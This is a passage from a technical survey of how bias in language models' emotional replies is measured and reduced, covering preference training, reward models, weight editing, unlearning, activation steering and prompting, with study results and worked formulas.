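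Herbert and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B on 100 other captions and their gender-swapped copies, giving both versions the same emotion labels. They repeated each caption ten times, with the labels in a different order each time, so the model would not learn the order. They also tried three prompting methods on the untuned model.

| Method | Labels given to women / men | Labels that differed significantly |
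|---|---|---|
| None | 3,008 / 2,920 | 1 (pleasure) |
| Instruction to disregard gender bias | 3,192 / 3,120 | 1 (pleasure, borderline) |
| Matching examples of a man and a woman | 5,204 / 5,106 | 5 |
| Reasoning before answering | 8,711 / 8,488 | 1 (happiness) |
| Fine-tuning | 5,739 / 5,711 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning eliminated the detectable bias and that prompting did not help. But untuned Mistral differed significantly on only one of 26 labels, about what chance would produce, so the drop to none after fine-tuning is very weak evidence that fine-tuning removed any bias. The five differences that appeared with the matching examples are harder to explain by chance, so that prompt may have made the bias worse.

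The test also treated the men's and women's captions as unrelated, although each pair describes the same scene. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives "fear" to 100 of 1,000 women and to 80 of the matching men. An ordinary chi-square test gives 2.4, which is not significant (p = 0.12). Now suppose that 75 scenes received the label in both versions, 25 only for the woman and 5 only for the man. McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs, gives:

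(25 − 5)² / (25 + 5) = 13.3

That is significant (p < 0.001). The unpaired test could therefore have missed real differences in Mistral both before and after fine-tuning. It should also produce false positives less than 5% of the time, so some of the four significant results in the first experiment may be real.

Fine-tuning may have made the counts for men and women more alike, since the median p-value across the 26 labels rose from 0.54 to 0.89. Rare labels could also produce high p-values, so confirming the change would require a paired analysis.

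In a workshop version of the study, Herbert and colleagues used different LoRA settings and added a gender-neutral copy of each training caption. The tuned model gave each person about 21 of the 26 labels on average, and never used the label for anger. A model that attributes nearly every emotion to everybody can pass a test that looks for gaps, but it is useless for deciding what someone feels. Neither version of the study compared the models' answers with the emotions that human annotators had chosen, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

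Another experiment in the 2025 version produced much larger differences. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then gave both copies the same 1,000 captions with gender removed. The table shows how often each copy chose some of the labels.

| Emotion | Tuned on women only | Tuned on men only |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 79 | 20 |
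| Fatigue | 71 | 24 |
| Surprise | 102 | 36 |
| Sympathy | 544 | 403 |
| Fear | 23 | 59 |
| Disquietment | 76 | 188 |
| Anger | 20 | 17 |

Fourteen of the 26 labels differed significantly, and ten remained significant after a Bonferroni adjustment. Because the test captions were identical, the difference must come from the training, but not necessarily from gender. The two training sets showed different people in different scenes, and the photographs of women may have included more people who looked tired or in pain. Comparing two random sets of captions about women would have shown how much of the difference came from the choice of photographs. Whatever the cause, training on 200 examples was enough to change how much suffering the model attributed to people whose gender was not stated.

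### Learning from a pair of replies

Fine-tuning shows a model what to write, but not what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows it both, by pairing a preferred reply with a rejected one. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute its popularity partly to its low computing cost. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

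- P is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole reply, given the message.
- P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β controls the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as *BiasGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting bias, defines it.

Suppose a man writes that his father died on Sunday and that he keeps crying at work. The preferred reply tells him that tears are natural so soon after losing a parent and asks whether he could take some time off. The rejected reply offers condolences and tells him to stay strong because his family will be leaning on him. Here are some invented figures, with β set to 0.1:

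| | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −42 | −40 |
| Log-probability after training | −40 | −43 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After training, the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × [2 − (−3)]) = −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. The model was initially about seven times as likely to write "stay strong" as the preferred reply, and is now about 20 times as likely to write the preferred reply.

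The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also be 0.47 if the preferred reply had become less likely by 1 and the rejected reply less likely by 6. The model would then be less likely to write either reply and more likely to write something that nobody had compared. Because the loss can fall while this happens, tracking it does not replace reading the replies the model now produces.

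The formula also doesn't compare men with women. If the model already comforted grieving women warmly, training on this pair might close a gap between its replies to men and women, but if it told everyone to be strong, training only on men's messages might create one. The obvious precaution is to include a matching pair in which a woman sends the same message and the same reply is preferred.

Developers often have a language model write the preference pairs. For example, *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using GPT-4 to change parts of sentences, then training a model with DPO on the resulting pairs to rewrite biased text. The model learns to write any stereotype that remains in the preferred versions.

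### How a reward model learns unequal warmth

Reinforcement learning needs a score for replies that nobody has rated, so developers train a reward model on people's choices. With S as the score, the usual loss for one comparison is:

loss = −log σ(S(chosen) − S(rejected))

The loss falls as the chosen reply's score rises relative to the other's. If raters disagree and a share p of them chooses the warm reply over a practical one, the loss is lowest when the warm reply's score minus the practical reply's score is log(p / (1 − p)).

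Raters can introduce unequal warmth without intending to. Suppose they compare the same two replies to a grieving user, and choose the warm one 75% of the time when the user is a woman but 50% when the user is a man. The reward model would learn to score the warm reply log(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1 higher than the other reply for the woman, and no higher for the man. Reinforcement learning would then push the model towards warmth with women only. Each rater would have seen the messages separately, so they might not notice the pattern.

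Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found that a reward model's scores can depend strongly on identity. They trained several reward models on public collections of preferences, including one from a Reddit legal advice forum, where votes showed which answers people preferred. They then put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer and checked which version scored higher.

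A reward model based on Llama 2 preferred the version of a text that began with "I am a woman." to the one that began with "I am a man." 90% of the time. It preferred "I am black." to "I am white." 79% of the time. The model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell by 9 percentage points when the better one began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman." Seven base models all showed strong preferences after training on data from the same forum, so the data is a more likely source than any one model's design. Augmenting the training data reduced the bias.

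A chatbot would rarely begin a reply with "I am a woman", so these figures measure how sensitive a reward model is and do not predict how a chatbot would treat women. When Demir and colleagues indicated the group in the user's message instead, their reward model gave higher scores for white and male users. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the reward model and on where the cue appears.

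Kumar and colleagues cite work by Mire and others in which reward models penalized African American Language. A developer who used such a model to reward empathy could teach a chatbot to avoid the dialect even in a story whose characters would speak it.

A simple test can detect unequal warmth before reinforcement learning begins. The developer scores a warm reply and a practical reply to both versions of a message, then calculates:

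difference = [S(warm) − S(practical)] for the woman − [S(warm) − S(practical)] for the man

In the invented example, the result is 1.1. Comparing only the warm reply's scores would be less informative, because they include the harmless constant bonus described earlier. In the reward model that Demir and colleagues used, that bonus was about 0.24 for white prompts and about the same for male prompts. The bonus that could affect training, which went to replies written for the same version of the prompt, was smaller, at about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

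### Preference training aimed at bias

A developer can also choose a reward that penalizes bias directly. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, compared three ways to do this. One was a variant of DPO. The second was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network to predict the reward. The third was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that Demir and colleagues used. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and the program compares each one with the others:

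advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four replies receive rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The last reply is 1.67 standard deviations above the average, so its advantage is +1.67 and training makes it more probable. The others get advantages of −1.00, −0.33 and −0.33. This works even when all four replies are biased, because the least biased one still gets a positive advantage. The method suits a problem with no single right answer, but it can also reinforce a bad reply because the others were worse.

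The researchers trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on 20,999 prompts, including the openings of social media comments and questions designed to elicit bias. The table shows the toxicity of text generated from BOLD prompts and the share of correct "cannot tell" answers on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different groups.

| Test | Untuned | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
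| Toxicity, all BOLD prompts | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Toxicity, BOLD gender prompts | 0.0060 | 0.0074 | 0.0068 | 0.0049 |
| Correct "cannot tell" answers, BBQ | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

GRPO did best on all three, while DPO and PPO slightly increased toxicity on the gender prompts. But the toxicity scores are averages, so they don't show whether the gap between groups narrowed. The reward model's training data also included sentences from BBQ, which makes BBQ a less independent test. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2, all three methods made its BBQ results worse. They suspect that 999 training questions of that kind were too few.

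Some of the new replies avoided bias by changing the subject. When a prompt claimed there was a jihadist in the White House, the GRPO model wrote about a friend who had served in the US Army. Changing the subject may be a reasonable way to avoid a hostile claim, but it would be a poor reply to someone describing abuse.

Evidence from stories is less encouraging. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to control the mix of genders and of positive and negative stories when models wrote about a day in the life of someone with a given occupation. No method was clearly best at controlling gender, among ordinary fine-tuning, DPO, the researchers' own method and the others tested. Sentiment was easier to control, and the researchers' method had the smallest average error across four models.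 They suggest that a model's associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. A method that works for one-word answers may therefore fail on stories.

### Bias after ordinary post-training

Developers mostly use preference training to make models more helpful, but it can widen gaps even when bias is not part of the task. In experiments by Demir and colleagues, it widened the gaps, yet the model looked less biased on BBQ after training, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed the problem. In the GAMA-Bench results, small Qwen3 models also blamed men more unequally after post-training.

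OpenAI's evidence, described earlier, suggests the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, however, that other measures at the same stage as reinforcement learning may have contributed to the drop in stereotypes. The gap in emotion was small in stories by the finished GPT-4o-mini. Their LLM judge rated the story for the user with a female name as having more character emotions in 52.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The judge tended to detect differences that people did not, so readers would probably notice an even smaller gap.

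Since the effect can go either way, "trained with human feedback" in a vendor's documents is no evidence that a model treats groups equally.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes post-training that deliberately treats users under 18 differently to protect them, with rules on matters such as self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. The model should not present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage those who seem to need more support to contact parents, teachers or other trusted people. In OpenAI's tests, Astra followed the rules better than its predecessor in all six categories. The tests did not measure whether teenagers receive as much warmth as adults. A developer with similar rules should list them in the written standard as acceptable differences, so that a test for age bias does not count them as faults.

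### Data size, balance and held-out tests

No study here establishes how many examples are enough to remove a bias from emotional text. The women-only and men-only experiment shows that 200 examples can be enough to shift emotions, so even a small training set is worth checking. One check is to fine-tune several copies of the model on different random samples of the same data. If the gap varies greatly between copies, the set is too small or too uneven to give a dependable result.

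The developer should balance the situation, the emotion and the type of reply across groups, ideally by using matched copies of each example that differ only in the user's group. A training set with 500 grieving men and 500 grieving women is still skewed if most of the women receive comfort and most of the men receive advice. Raters should not see a user's group when it has no bearing on the reply. When it does matter, as with a funeral at a mosque, the developer should include separate examples that use the information well, or the model may learn to ignore it everywhere.

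If the man's version of a message is in the training set and the matched woman's version is in the test set, the model has practically seen the answer. Demir and colleagues avoided this by dividing their data into four parts and keeping every variant of a conversation in the same part. They trained on three parts, tested on the fourth, and repeated the process until every part had served as the test. For emotional text, it would also be wise to hold out whole kinds of situation. A model trained on bereavement and divorce should be tested on redundancy or illness, to show whether it has learned equal treatment or only a set of suitable replies.

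A bias test should supply the user's identity the same way the finished product does. Eloundou and colleagues found that rates of harmful stereotypes in GPT-4o-mini were about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions. The developer should run the test on the starting model, after supervised fine-tuning, and again after preference training. If bias appears only after preference training, the developer should first check the reward model and its raters.

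## Editing weights and steering internal activations

Anyone with a finished model's weights can also change its behaviour more directly, by subtracting a learned bias from the weights, training the model to make stereotypes less likely, or altering its activations while it writes. Most tests of these methods use stereotype benchmarks and multiple-choice questions, not emotional text.

### Subtracting a bias from the weights

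*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the task vector, which is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Adding the vector to the original weights strengthens the behaviour that the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, describe how to use it against bias:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model to give biased replies.
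2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights: τ = W_biased − W.
3. Move the original the opposite way: W_new = W − τ.

If one weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.53 in the biased copy, τ is 0.03 and the new weight is 0.47. A developer can multiply τ by a smaller or larger number to weaken or strengthen the edit.

Subtracting τ can remove more than the bias, because τ contains everything the copy learned. For example, a copy trained on stories about furious men and weeping women learns the stereotype, but it also learns to write intense stories about quarrels, so subtracting τ could make every character less emotional. In tests by Xu and colleagues, task vectors often reduced bias but also damaged general abilities.

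One possible remedy is to fine-tune a second copy on the same stories with the genders swapped, and use the difference between the two copies as τ. Both copies would learn the quarrels and the style, so these should largely cancel out. But stereotypes may still be hard to reduce. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) notes that earlier work had mainly used task vectors against toxicity, which is easier to reduce than social bias.

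### Targeted editing and unlearning

Targeted editing changes only a few weights. One method, BiasEdit, trains small extra networks to calculate the changes. As Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, describe it, the training combines two aims:

editing loss = gap between P(stereotype) and P(anti-stereotype) + λ × change in predictions for unrelated text

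The method in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) finds the layer that contributes most to a stereotype, such as the link between women and nursing, and adds a small module there to even out the probabilities.

Unlearning raises the loss on stereotyped text. The simplest version reverses ordinary training, but the loss can rise without limit and ruin the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, use a gentler formula in a method called BiasUnlearn:

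forget loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(P(stereotype) / P₀(stereotype)))

The symbols P, P₀ and σ mean the same as in the DPO formula. With β set to 1 for illustration, the forget loss starts at 1.39. It falls to 0.19 when the stereotype is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. There is little left to gain by then, so training stops pushing. The full objective also holds other behaviour in place:

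total loss = a × forget loss + b × retention loss + c × drift penalty

The retention loss is the ordinary next-token loss on anti-stereotyped text. The drift penalty measures how much the edited model's predictions on unrelated text differ from the original model's. For emotional text, a developer might make "After the argument, she cried" less likely, train on "After the argument, she shouted", and check for drift on a sentence about a late train.

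Making a model less likely to produce a stereotyped sentence and more likely to produce its opposite can reverse the bias. The researchers therefore added some anti-stereotyped sentences to the forget set, and swapped the two sets for any type of bias whose stereotype score fell below 50, the neutral score.

The table compares BiasUnlearn with BiasEdit and with fine-tuning on anti-stereotyped text. All the scores come from StereoSet.

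| Method | Stereotype score, Mistral-7B | Stereotype score, Llama 3 8B | Changes in language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 67.7 | Starting scores: 92.3 and 94.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.6 | 55.2 | +1.7 and +4.3 |
| BiasEdit | 45.9 | 45.2 | −13.6 and −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.9 | 51.7 | −0.4 and −1.4 |

The last column lists the smaller change first because the published table seems to have swapped the two models' figures. The paper calculates its combined scores from the other two scores, and most of them fit only if the figures are swapped back. Either way, BiasEdit overshot neutral and badly damaged both models' language ability, while BiasUnlearn did neither.

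The retention loss protected language ability the most. Removing it in a test on GPT-2 Large lowered the language score from 93.0 to 57.7. Without the drift penalty or the mixed forget set, the score fell less, but the bias reversed.

A model can average 50 without treating each sentence fairly. It would also score 50 if it strongly favoured the stereotype in half the sentences and strongly opposed it in the other half. Swapping the two halves would reverse the model's preference in every sentence but leave the average unchanged.

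A correction trained on one model can also work on a model fine-tuned from it. The researchers trained a LoRA correction on the pretrained Llama 3 and loaded it into the instruction-tuned version. This lowered that version's stereotype score from 66.0 to 50.8 and its language score by about one point. The researchers conclude that bias is set during pretraining, and that models fine-tuned from an unbiased one will be essentially unbiased too. The second claim is too strong, because later training can add new bias, as the caption experiments by Herbert and colleagues suggest.

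### Steering a model while it runs

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations. It takes four steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ only in the feature of interest, such as "He is" and "She is".
2. Run both through the model and record the activations, h, at one layer.
3. Subtract one from the other and average over all the pairs: v = average of [h(x) − h(x′)].
4. Add the vector or remove it whenever the model runs.

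To add: h_new = h + αv

To remove: h_new = h − α(h · u)u, where u is v scaled to a length of 1

The developer chooses the strength, α. For example, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h · u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Full removal leaves (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u.

The vector's meaning depends on the pairs used to compute it. Pairs such as "He is" and "She is" give a group direction, and removing it pushes the model towards group-blindness, much as the embedding penalty did. Removing a bias direction, computed from pairs of biased and unbiased answers, should leave more of the model's knowledge about groups intact.

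*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) built a bias direction from 110 pairs of BBQ questions. In each pair, one copy of the question ended with the stereotyped answer and the other with a neutral one. It also trained a simple classifier to detect from the activations when the model was about to give a biased answer, and added the direction only then.

Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ rose from 71% to 90%, and its general knowledge hardly changed. The gain depended on the detector, because adding the vector every time lowered accuracy to 62%. BBQ is a lenient test, though, because the detector was trained on most of its questions. On UNQOVER, a separate set of similar questions, accuracy rose from 21% to 58%.

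The effect on open-ended text was much smaller. GPT-4 rated the stereotyping in each model's continuations on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3's average rating fell from 19.4 to 19.2, and the largest drop among the six models was from 20.3 to 14.2. Average sentiment, which does not measure gaps between groups, rose in five models and fell in Llama 3.

*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias in Mistral-7B. Results improved by 12.8% on BBQ, which supplied the training pairs, by 8.3% on another bias test and by only 1% on StereoSet. During tuning, the steering strength that worked best on BBQ reduced general knowledge by 3.8%, and stronger steering made the BBQ results worse.

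### When steering only makes a model less willing to answer

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, showed that some of these gains come from models declining to answer. BBQ's bias score for questions with no clear answer is:

score = share of questions answered × (2 × share of those answers that are stereotyped − 1)

Suppose a model answers 90% of these questions and 70% of its answers are stereotyped. Its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If steering makes it answer only 45% of the questions, the score halves to 0.18, although 70% of its answers are still stereotyped.

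When the researchers steered a Qwen model with seven billion weights, this score fell in all 11 categories. On questions where the text gave the answer, bias fell in only eight. In a test of 1,500 such questions, 20.8% of the answers wrongly switched to "cannot tell". But a small Llama model became less biased without answering less often, so the problem depends on the model. A steered support chatbot might seem fairer because it gives everybody vague replies.

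The alternative method calculates which direction most favours the anti-stereotyped answer over the stereotyped one while leaving the score for "cannot tell" roughly unchanged. On the Qwen model, it disturbed the answer rate 14 times less and changed preferences four times more. Versions without the limit on the "cannot tell" score did about as well, so most of the benefit came from targeting the answers directly.

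An intervention can also reduce bias in a model's activations but increase it in the output. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that removing the gender direction from a recommendation system based on Qwen3-32B reduced the bias measured in its activations nearly eightfold but more than doubled the bias in its film recommendations. Social biases may also be harder to locate than other errors of judgement. *CogBias* (2026) found that classifiers detected them less accurately from the activations of two models with 70 billion weights or more.

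Activation patching is one way to find the right layer. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) recommends it because it tests cause and effect. In the quarrel example, a developer would run the man's version, replace the activations at one layer with those from the woman's version, and see whether anger becomes less likely. If nothing changes, that layer is a poor place to steer. Anderson and colleagues tested their approach on tables of data, so its value for text is unproven.

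### Do emotion and group directions overlap?

Removing a group direction could also weaken any emotion directions that overlap with it. Language models do have emotion directions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions. To find each emotion's direction, they averaged the activations for that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions.

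The main axis of the resulting vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant and correlated with human ratings at 0.81. Adding a vector made the model write text that matched that vector's emotion. The model also used nearly the same vectors for the user, the assistant and an invented "Person 1". If it uses one sadness vector for both men and women, a correction that weakens this vector will make the model write both as less sad.

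Models other than Claude show similar results. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that emotion vectors in Google's Gemma also favour words for the matching emotion. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found a shared emotion space across eight datasets in five languages. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) cites a study in which steering Llama and Qwen along the axes of pleasantness and intensity also changed how readily they refused requests.

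However, no one appears to have published a measurement of how much these emotion directions overlap with directions for gender, race or religion. Models link anger with men in their output, but that link could arise in a later layer without the directions overlapping. "Gay" heads the list of words that Claude's anger vector makes less likely, which is a small hint of overlap, but it could reflect the word's older meaning, "cheerful", rather than an association with a group.

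The closest measurement of whether emotion directions also encode identity comes from a speech model, and it covers individual voices rather than social groups. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compared emotion directions built from the same ten speakers with directions built from separate halves of the group. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices, which shows that an emotion direction can encode identity.

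A developer can measure the overlap between a group direction, g, and an emotion direction, e:

cosine = (g · e) / (|g| × |e|)

share of e's length left after removing g = √(1 − cosine²)

A cosine of 0.1 would leave 99.5% of the emotion direction, 0.5 would leave 87%, and 0.8 would leave 60%. The most useful choice for e is the difference between anger and sadness, because a model that loses it can no longer tell the two apart. A related measure, in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), compares a sentiment direction with the whole space of emotions, and would work for a group direction too:

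coverage = |part of g inside the emotion space|² / |g|²

The pairs must not create the overlap themselves. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) builds its gender direction from sentences ChatGPT wrote about common gender stereotypes. If such sentences describe women crying, the "gender" direction will contain sadness. Neutral pairs avoid this but may miss indirect cues. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that explicit racial labels and indirect cues, such as a person's language, activated only some of the same neurons.

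### Who can use these methods, and what to test

Only developers who have the model's weights can use these methods. Editing the weights is simpler to deploy because the edited model runs as usual. Steering needs extra code every time the model runs, but the developer can change its strength or switch it off at once.

After each change, the developer should run these tests on the original and altered models:

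1. Measure the between-group gap on the product's own emotional text. For steering, repeat the test with a random vector of the same length. If that narrows the gap as much, the chosen direction is not the reason.
2. Give the model scenarios with a known emotion, and check that it still distinguishes anger from sadness for every group.
3. Count refusals, vague replies and emotion words. A smaller gap is no improvement if the model has stopped naming feelings.
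4. Test messages where the group should matter, such as the one about a funeral at a mosque.
5. Test language ability and bias about other groups, since Chand and colleagues found that correcting one bias often worsened another.
6. Add the group direction at several strengths, as the steering audit does, and see whether the emotions in the text still change with it.

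## Prompting, self-revision and controlled decoding

A deployer without a model's weights can change the prompt, ask for a revision, choose among several drafts or, with access to token probabilities, change how the program picks each token. The tests closest to emotional text measured the tone of answers about mental health and of short continuations. Most other tests used multiple-choice questions.

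### Fairness instructions

The simplest method is to tell the model to be fair. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested this on Llama and Qwen models, whose answers differed between users from different social groups. The researchers added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that asked the model to reflect on potential biases and give fair advice. The number of significant differences between groups fell from 16 to 9 for questions about politics, but only from 15 to 14 for government benefits, and stayed at 18 for salaries. Prompting did not reduce the number of significant differences in the caption tests by Herbert and colleagues.

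*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of a model's existing bias persists through prompting. The researchers used WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it as the pronoun's referent when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They did this first using the model's next-token probabilities and then using multiple-choice prompts. In all four models tested, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher across 40 occupations.

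A correlation that high means the pattern of bias persisted, though its size may have changed. With a multiple-choice prompt, the average bias of the largest Llama model fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points, but the model still linked mostly the same occupations with men.

The table shows what several debiasing prompts did to a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. Accuracy covers only the sentences with one correct answer.

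| Prompt | Average bias (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 94.9% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 94.2% |
| Explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 29.0 | 94.0% |
| Answer, then remove any bias | 29.6 | 93.6% |
| Answer with neutral placeholders first | 5.7 | 90.3% |
| Claim that most people in each job defy the stereotype | 9.3 | 96.0% |

The placeholder method hides the words that could trigger a stereotype, has the model reason about the remaining facts, and then restores the words. It worked well on this model, but on Mistral and Falcon models the correlation with the original bias stayed at 0.93 or higher. The last prompt contained claims such as "most flutists are men". An equivalent prompt for emotional text might include the claim that most men cry after quarrels, and the model could repeat that falsehood to a user.

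Placeholders could be more useful in stories, as in the design for synthetic training examples described earlier. A program could first prompt the model to say what "Person A" feels, then prompt it to write the scene with names and that emotion.

### Personality personas

Companion apps often give a model a personality. Feng and colleagues tested whether a kind persona makes a model treat people more equally, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each of their 12 personas was high or low on one of the six traits in HEXACO, a standard model of personality: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The highly agreeable persona, for example, forgave wrongs and easily controlled its temper.

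On a 100-item personality questionnaire, the models' scores generally moved in the requested direction, but the relationships between traits were less human. The pattern of correlations between traits correlated with the human pattern at 0.43 for DeepSeek and 0.06 for Llama, compared with 0.56 between different groups of people.

The first bias test used BBQ questions whose text did not reveal the answer. A score of 0 meant no lean towards stereotypes, and 100 meant every answer was stereotyped. Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on gender, race and sexual orientation, but 70 on physical appearance and 47 on socioeconomic status. No persona reduced bias consistently, and some made it much worse. With a persona low in honesty-humility, Llama scored 100 on physical appearance and socioeconomic status.

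In the second test, the models continued BOLD's Wikipedia openings about gender, race, religion and political ideology. The text often became more positive whether a trait was high or low, so the positive tone did not depend on the persona being kind. The gaps between groups mostly stayed within the range that chance could explain. Only a small minority of the 144 changes had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and these went in both directions:

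| Model and persona | Gap measured | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, high agreeableness | Race | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini, high emotionality | Religion | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Llama, low agreeableness | Gender | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Sentiment scores ran from −1 to 1, so the last change is large. A developer might have recommended personas as a remedy after testing GPT-4o-mini only on race, but would have warned against them after testing it only on religion.

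Still, the other results do not show that personas leave gaps unchanged. With only 50 texts per group, the gender test could have detected only a very large change, and the interval for GPT-4o-mini's gap without a persona ran from 0.04 to 0.30. Nearly every persona widened GPT-4o-mini's religion gap, but each model's personas were all compared with the same default texts, so an unusually small gap in those texts could have produced much of that pattern by chance.

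The third test was word association. The model had to assign every word on a list, some positive and some negative, to one of two groups, such as a marginalized group and a mainstream one. The score was:

share of the marginalized group's words that are negative + share of the mainstream group's words that are positive − 1

A score of 1 means that the model assigned all the negative words to the marginalized group and all the positive ones to the mainstream group. The models averaged between 0.93 and 1.00 without a persona, and most personas changed nothing. The largest drop was 0.43, for one combination of model, persona and topic. This test shows that strong associations remain in models that avoid some stereotypes when answering questions. But it forces a choice that a model writing a story would not have to make, so it is weak evidence of how the model would portray people's feelings.

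Feng and colleagues conclude that personas affect a model's output more than its underlying associations. A safer, narrower conclusion for deployers is that a short personality description does not dependably correct bias. The study did not test longer personas or instructions about particular kinds of unequal treatment.

### Answers about mental health

In *Mental Health Equity in LLMs*, Haider, Gorti and colleagues (2025) tested debiasing prompts on a subject closer to emotional support. They asked four models how belonging to a group, such as older or Hispanic people, helps or harms someone with a condition such as depression. Each prompt included three social media posts as evidence and limited the answer to 120 words.

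The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with a role-play prompt and an explicit instruction to reduce bias. Each cell in the table gives three bias scores, for tone, demographic group and mental-health condition, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Role-play | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.6 | 0.67 / 0.59 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.19 / 0.52 |
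| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 / 0.30 / 0.38 | 0.19 / 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.77 / 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.43 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.39 |
| Llama 4 | 0.67 / 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.28 |

The two debiasing prompts lowered 21 of the 24 scores compared with the ordinary prompt. The explicit instruction lowered all of Claude's and Llama's scores, but raised Jamba's bias about conditions by half and Gemma's demographic bias by more than a quarter. Deployers therefore need to retest a prompt that works on one model before using it on another.

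Adding solved BBQ questions to the ordinary prompt lowered every score. The paper reports reductions of 66% to 94%, but its figures show that Gemma's tone score fell by 56% and its demographic score by 26%. The paper also gives no formula for the scores, so it is unclear what a fall from 0.67 to 0.20 would mean for a reader.

One pair of answers shows how a more positive tone can mislead. Both prompts told Claude to avoid stereotypes and asked how being Hispanic positively affects a person with anxiety. Without the BBQ examples, Claude answered that the posts described stigma and a lack of open discussion. When the examples were added, it listed benefits, including open discussion that reduces stigma, which contradicts its other answer about the same posts.

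The questions also invited generalizations about groups, which a good reply to one anxious person would avoid. The original posts contained so few statements about race that Claude wrote 176 substitute posts for that category. Any stereotypes in those posts became part of the evidence the models had to use.

### Revising a first draft

In self-revision, a model writes an answer and is then prompted to find and remove bias in it. The method needs no special access, but it roughly doubles the running time and depends on the model detecting its own mistakes.

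Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, found that ordinary models were poor at correcting themselves. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to correct itself, its average score across six fairness tests and two reasoning tests fell 9.5 points, from 52.3 to 42.8 (higher is better). Three other models lost between 6.5 and 13.5 points.

Llama got worse on seven of the eight tests. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 67%, which suggests that the request made it less confident in correct answers as well as biased ones. Llama improved only on UNQOVER, a set of questions that cannot be answered from the text, where expressing uncertainty is often the right response.

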